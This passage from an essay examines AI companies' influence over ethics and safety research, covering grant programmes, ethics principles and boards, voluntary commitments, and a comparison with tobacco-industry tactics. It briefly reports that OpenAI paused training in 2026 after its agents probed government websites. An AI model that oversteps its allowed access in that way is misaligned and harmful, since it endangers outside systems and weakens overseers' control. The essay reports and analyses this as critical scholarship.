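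For AI research, the count depends heavily on what qualifies as a tie. Gnewuch and Ruas looked at acknowledged funding and found that 10% of papers at ten top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 had company money. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, instead found that 28% of 58,687 papers on language processing had at least one author with an industry affiliation. The share for 2024 was more than a third. Both results are compatible with the 97% in the Grey Hoodie study, which covered whole careers.

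No study appears to have tested whether funding from AI companies changes the findings of AI ethics or safety research. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest that future work compare researchers' output before and after they join a company. Someone could also repeat Barnes and Bero's analysis with, for example, reviews of whether chatbots harm teenagers. That would require reliable information about which authors have industry ties, but when Bosten and Kleinberg wrote, the main language-processing conferences did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest.

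Policy writing has the same gap in disclosure. Casper and colleagues point to a 2024 article on "evidence-based" AI policy, which argued that far-reaching regulation should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of its 17 authors, including a Meta vice president and several founders of AI companies, had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. Readers should have known about these ties, but the ties don't explain why the other 12 authors signed, and all 17 may have believed what they wrote.

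### What AI companies now offer academics

Industrial selection occurs when a funder chooses among applicants, so it matters who makes the choice. In September 2026 OpenAI offered $5 million for research on how AI affects teenagers, with up to $1 million per project. According to OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), a panel of "internal experts and advisors" picks the winners. One good criterion is that projects should produce trustworthy findings whether or not these favour AI companies, but the panel also considers how well a project complements OpenAI's own research agenda. Grantees must send the company an interim update and a final report, but publication is encouraged rather than required, so a grantee could meet every condition without ever publishing unwelcome results.

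OpenAI reports in *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) that it received more than 1,000 applications for an earlier programme worth at most $2 million. Its own team reviewed them. A panel choosing from so many applications could easily fill a programme with sound projects that were unlikely to embarrass the company, perhaps without noticing, but there is no evidence that OpenAI's panel did so.

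Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is spending far more. Its $200 million fund supports research on preparing society for AI's economic effects. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, with none below $1 million, and only institutions can apply. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) sets five priorities: AI's impact on workers in firms, retraining, income support, workers' stakes in AI-driven growth, and public investment. Some of this research could prove expensive for Anthropic, such as work comparing taxes on computing power and automation. But all five priorities concern adapting to AI, and none covers whether companies should deploy it more slowly. Anthropic welcomes proposals outside the list but is less likely to fund them. O'Connor (2026), in *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money*, calls the social sciences "funding-starved",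 so grants of this size could strongly influence which questions researchers study.

Companies can also let someone else choose which projects to fund. OpenAI has given $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total, to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute for research on keeping AI systems under control and acting as intended. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the money does not influence the selection process. This arrangement is close to Abdalla and Abdalla's idea of paying national funding bodies. OpenAI could still decline to contribute again if it disliked the results, but that would give it much less control over the research than picking the projects.

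The best reply to demands for full independence is that researchers need more from companies than money. OpenAI argues that some alignment research depends on the most advanced models and a great deal of computing power, which independent researchers often lack. Outsiders who study a platform also need data that only the company holds. Abdalla and Abdalla concede the problem. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) reject an "absolute firewall" partly because collaboration can give academics data they could not otherwise get.

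Controlling researchers' access gives a company much the same power as funding them. When Meta worked with academics on studies of the 2020 US election, the researchers needed its approval for every experimental design, and the independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". In an earlier project, Meta gave researchers a dataset that lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences, and nobody noticed until several papers had come out. There is no indication that Meta did this deliberately, but outsiders had no way to check the data.

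In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that give academics AI models or computing power, six of them run by AI companies. Six of the ten did not state how long access lasts, and seven reported no measure of use or results. Researchers who depend on a programme with no stated duration may have no written assurance that they can finish a study, which is a problem if their early results look bad for the provider.

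Abdalla and Abdalla think the law could force companies to let unaffiliated academics examine their systems. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want regulators to widen access to data, and see the European Union's Digital Services Act as a start. With a legal right to the data, researchers would no longer have to stay on good terms with a company to study it, though someone would still have to pay for the computing power. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also want journals to require independent ethical approval for company experiments on people and to punish authors who hide their ties.

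## What the record of AI ethics principles and boards shows

Companies publish their ethics principles and announce their advisory boards, so critics don't need leaked memos or CV searches to compare them with what the companies later did. Deciding what counts as failure is harder, because a principle can be sincere but too vague to rule anything out, and a board can give good advice that nobody has to follow.

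### The charge against ethics principles

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that policymakers who could not or would not regulate technology were turning to ethics as the "easy" or "soft" option. One of Wagner's main examples was a public body, the European Commission, which planned to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why it did not simply apply those rights to technology. People would have no legal recourse when a company ignored the guidelines.

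The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group that wrote the guidelines, reached a similar view. A presentation by Metzinger (2019) defines ethics-washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Of the group's 52 members, 23 came from companies and only four were philosophers. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, Metzinger and another member, from the retailer Zalando, originally had the job of drafting "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. By March 2019, none were left in the guidelines. Extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* show that Metzinger still thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject.

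The EU later passed the AI Act, which bans systems that pose an "unacceptable risk" to fundamental rights and requires checks on high-risk ones before sale. If the companies hoped the guidelines would replace regulation, they failed. The guidelines may have delayed or softened the law, but they may also have helped prepare for it.

Rodrigo Ochigame, who had spent 14 months as a researcher in the MIT Media Lab's AI ethics group, argued in The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) that technology companies can accept having no regulation, or mild rules that require technical adjustments, but oppose laws that ban a profitable product. In Ochigame's view, talk of "ethical AI" suits them because it treats a controversial tool as something to fix rather than ban. In 2019, for example, San Francisco and several other cities banned their own agencies from using facial recognition, while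 Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a weaker law that would require tests for bias. Ochigame's charge concerns how companies define the issue, so it could be true even if every company followed its principles.

### The Partnership on AI and Google's council

Ochigame's main example is the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. Academic and non-profit groups also joined. In November 2018 its staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on a California bill expanding the use of algorithms that help decide whether to jail people before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues opposed these tools outright because of their own research, but the draft listed minimum requirements for using them responsibly. After they objected, the staff added to the draft that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without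 an individual hearing. Joichi Ito, the lab's director, complained privately that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say".

Ochigame notes that the concession was easy because none of the major member companies sold such tools. But because the companies had little money at stake, the bill is a poor test of the charge. A dispute over facial recognition, a market all five founders operated in, would have been a better test.

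Access Now, a digital rights group, left the Partnership in 2020, saying it had not changed its member companies. Ochigame had urged the Media Lab to leave too, but Ito kept it in. People who stay in such bodies often argue that someone worse would replace them if they left. Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues, in *When There's no Fun in Funding*, reply that this argument could justify almost anything, and that academics should agree on limits together so that nobody replaces those who leave. That could work in a small field, but companies can find advisers well outside university ethics departments.

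On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside board, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, to consider hard questions arising under its AI principles, such as facial recognition. Critics inside and outside the company attacked the choice of members, especially Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it. This shows that Google responded to pressure over the membership, but the council ended too soon to show whether Google would have taken its advice.

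### Google's weapons pledge

Google's AI principles lasted longer. The company published them in June 2018, three months after news broke that it was supplying the Pentagon with computer vision for use in combat zones. In them, it pledged not to design AI for weapons. That October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the necessary government certifications, so it may have been unable to win the contract even without the principles.

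In February 2025 Google dropped the weapons pledge, citing competition between countries for leadership in AI in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape. It argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals.

Many people who are not paid by Google hold this view, and it may be right. But a pledge not to build weapons is only useful if it holds when there are strong reasons to build them, and Google dropped its pledge without needing anyone's permission. The pledge probably constrained the company for a while, so "ethics-washing" is too strong a word for the whole period. Still, a government that had relied on the pledge instead of a law would have been left with no restriction in 2025.

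### Disputes over companies' own research

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers wanted the paper withdrawn or the Google employees' names taken off it, and Google said the paper overlooked relevant research. Gebru set conditions for staying. Google says it accepted her resignation, while Gebru says Google fired her.

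Both sides accept that Google tried to keep its name off a critical paper by researchers it employed to study such problems, and this matters more than how Gebru's job ended. The paper came out the following March, so readers can judge its quality, but they cannot see how managers would have treated an equally flawed paper with a more flattering conclusion. Google's instruction to another team to "strike a positive tone" gives some reason to suspect that managers would have been more lenient.

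Similarly, WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish economic research with unfavourable findings. OpenAI disputes this. Because the allegation concerns unpublished work, outsiders would need a list of the studies OpenAI's economists began and what happened to each one to settle it.

### What studies across companies have found

These cases are famous because something went wrong, so they may not be typical. Ali, Christin and colleagues studied more ordinary work in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. One of the four researchers worked at Google.

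The ethics staff mostly found their colleagues friendly and willing to help. But the companies organised work around product launches, and teams could easily neglect an ethics review that might delay one. The companies also rewarded measurable results, and a harm that never happened is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff depended on. With little support from senior leaders, the staff had to persuade each team themselves, and they took personal risks when they objected.

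Ali and colleagues call this "decoupling", meaning a gap between an organisation's official policy, its daily practice and the results. A company might announce a policy and ignore it, or carry it out faithfully and achieve very little. Outsiders could mistake an ineffective programme for a cynical one. The interviews suggest that many ethics staff were sincere but had little power.

The study cannot show how common this was. The team contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. People with complaints may have been more willing to talk, or the people with the worst stories may have been legally barred from talking. Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief on the study, says that "relatively few" companies have made meaningful changes, but 25 interviews cannot establish that. The interviews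 are also several years old, and AI companies have changed a lot since.

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, studied what OpenAI tells the public, using 424 articles from its website dated between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 (3.8%) used "ethics" or a related word. The article that used these words most announced a new compliance officer and used them to describe his previous job at Uber. In 2024 the articles used "safe" and its variants 687 times and "risk" 386 times, but "ethics" only seven times. Ethical terms were more common in research publications, appearing in 31 of 180 (17%).

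Wilfley and colleagues report "significant ethics washing", but their figures do not support this. Ethics-washing requires a display of ethics, and OpenAI hardly used the word. Preventing harm is also an ethical aim, whatever a company calls it. Word counts can also mislead. Use of "policy" surged in 2017 and 2018 largely because it is a technical term in machine learning. Most importantly, the study did not compare OpenAI's language with its conduct. It better supports a narrower claim, that OpenAI presents the problems of AI mainly as matters of safety and risk. This could draw attention away from questions such as who loses work or who gets to decide, so it bears on issue definition.

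*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a more direct test. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight commitments on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting. The paper divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model.

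A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the companies had mostly not agreed to publish evidence of compliance and have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. High scores are not entirely reliable either. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they did not make any. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

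The indicator most relevant to the ethics-washing charge was whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, which deal with misuse and harm to users. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection passed, and OpenAI failed despite having the best overall score. Other companies may have had strong teams that they did not describe. But describing a team's powers reveals very little, so companies have less reason to keep them secret than they do with security measures.

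The scores also don't measure what companies would have done without the commitments. Many would have tested their models anyway. Tobacco companies knew that their voluntary agreements were ineffective, but no evidence has emerged that the AI companies knew this about their commitments.

### Telling serious ethics offices from symbolic ones

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, shares the concern about ethics-washing but warns against treating moral philosophy as nothing more than a cover for bad behaviour. Bietti argues that ethics is a way of reasoning about which policies are better, and that people need it to criticise companies as well as to defend them. This seems right. Ochigame's objection to jailing people on the basis of an algorithm is itself an ethical argument, and critics could challenge Google's weapons work more easily because the company had written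 down a principle.

Bietti's point does not help decide which ethics boards to trust. Wagner proposed minimum standards, including independent outside oversight, transparent decisions and a clear statement of what happens when a company's commitments conflict with the law. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, focus on power and argue that an ethics office is more than symbolic if it helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, is hard to replace, and is central to the organisation's work. An office is central if its work connects with that of other units and closing it would quickly disrupt the organisation.

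They add questions that an outsider could ask about a company's ethics office. Do some projects need its approval? Has it ever refused? What is its budget? Can the company fire its members? May employees criticise the company freely? If a company advertises its ethics office but will not answer, they count this as evidence of ethics-washing, though not proof.

Google's council does badly on these criteria. Its members were unpaid outsiders who would have met four times a year, and research teams could have ignored their recommendations. Biddle and colleagues argue that even if the council had lasted longer, closing it would not have disrupted Google much.

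The disruption test is odd for an ethics office, however. Closing an office with a real veto would remove a safeguard, but it might also speed up product launches and make the company's daily work run more smoothly. A better test is whether the office has ever stopped something, because that is much harder for a company to fake.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a harder case. *Fortune* reported in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to go public, that the trust elects a majority of the company's board and that its trustees may not directly hold company stock. Because it chooses most of the directors, the trust is central to the company in a way that Google's council never was, and Anthropic cannot simply ignore it. But it acts through those directors and does not review projects as an ethics office usually would. Its powers have no end date, but they can be amended. The power to elect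 directors is not yet evidence of restraint, and how much protection the trust offers depends on who can change the rules, how easily they can do so, and whether its directors would block a profitable release.

### OpenAI's training pause and its dismissals

A sacrifice is better evidence of commitment than a set of principles, because a company that only wanted good publicity could get it by giving up less. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was its second pause in three months. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that in August the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold for longer.

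These pauses were probably expensive. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the August slowdown could put OpenAI and Anthropic on different release schedules as both prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had said it did not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. The September pause also led to a lasting change. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that OpenAI will no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training.

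OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, because a model that breaks into other people's computers could bring lawsuits and new regulation. Even a company with no interest in ethics might have paused. These motives make it harder to predict what OpenAI would do about a danger that threatened only outsiders, though they do not make the pause less useful to the public. The company also decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

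Eight days after training resumed, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was part of the job. All three feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

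Without the investigation's findings, nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right. A company with dangerous models needs rules about sensitive information, and safety researchers can break them. But outsiders learn about risks inside a laboratory largely from the people who work there, so a wrongful dismissal would do harm far beyond the loss of three jobs. The firings are also compatible with the pause, since OpenAI may be willing to slow its own training while tightly controlling who tells the public why that was necessary.

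### Whether admitting danger breaks the parallel

The most obvious objection to the comparison is that tobacco companies denied for decades that their product was dangerous, while AI companies say publicly that theirs could be. No cigarette company in the 1950s halted production and told the public that its next brand might be too harmful to sell, but OpenAI published its reasons for slowing down, including the risk that its new models could carry out serious cyberattacks.

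There is a strong objection to comparing AI companies with the tobacco companies that funded doubt about the harms of smoking: a company cannot easily cast doubt on a harm while warning about it. It could still be open about one danger and evasive about another, which is why the dispute over OpenAI's economic research matters. But Anthropic's fund for research on AI's economic effects is hard to reconcile with an industry-wide effort to hide them.

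The objection is much weaker against the comparison with later tobacco CSR, because programmes such as British American Tobacco's Partnership for Change did not require the company to deny that smoking is harmful. An AI company that warns of catastrophe can also ask officials for meetings, and it has a better argument for them than British American Tobacco had, because it understands its models better than most officials do. Officials may then spend their time on the dangers the company has chosen to discuss and on remedies that let it keep building.

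Tobacco companies turned to CSR after lawsuits had exposed them, while several AI companies warned of extreme risks before any court forced them to. These warnings also give governments a reason to regulate the companies, which suggests that avoiding regulation is not their only aim. But a company can sincerely believe that its product is dangerous and still use that belief to gain access to officials, so its sincerity does not settle how much influence they should give it.
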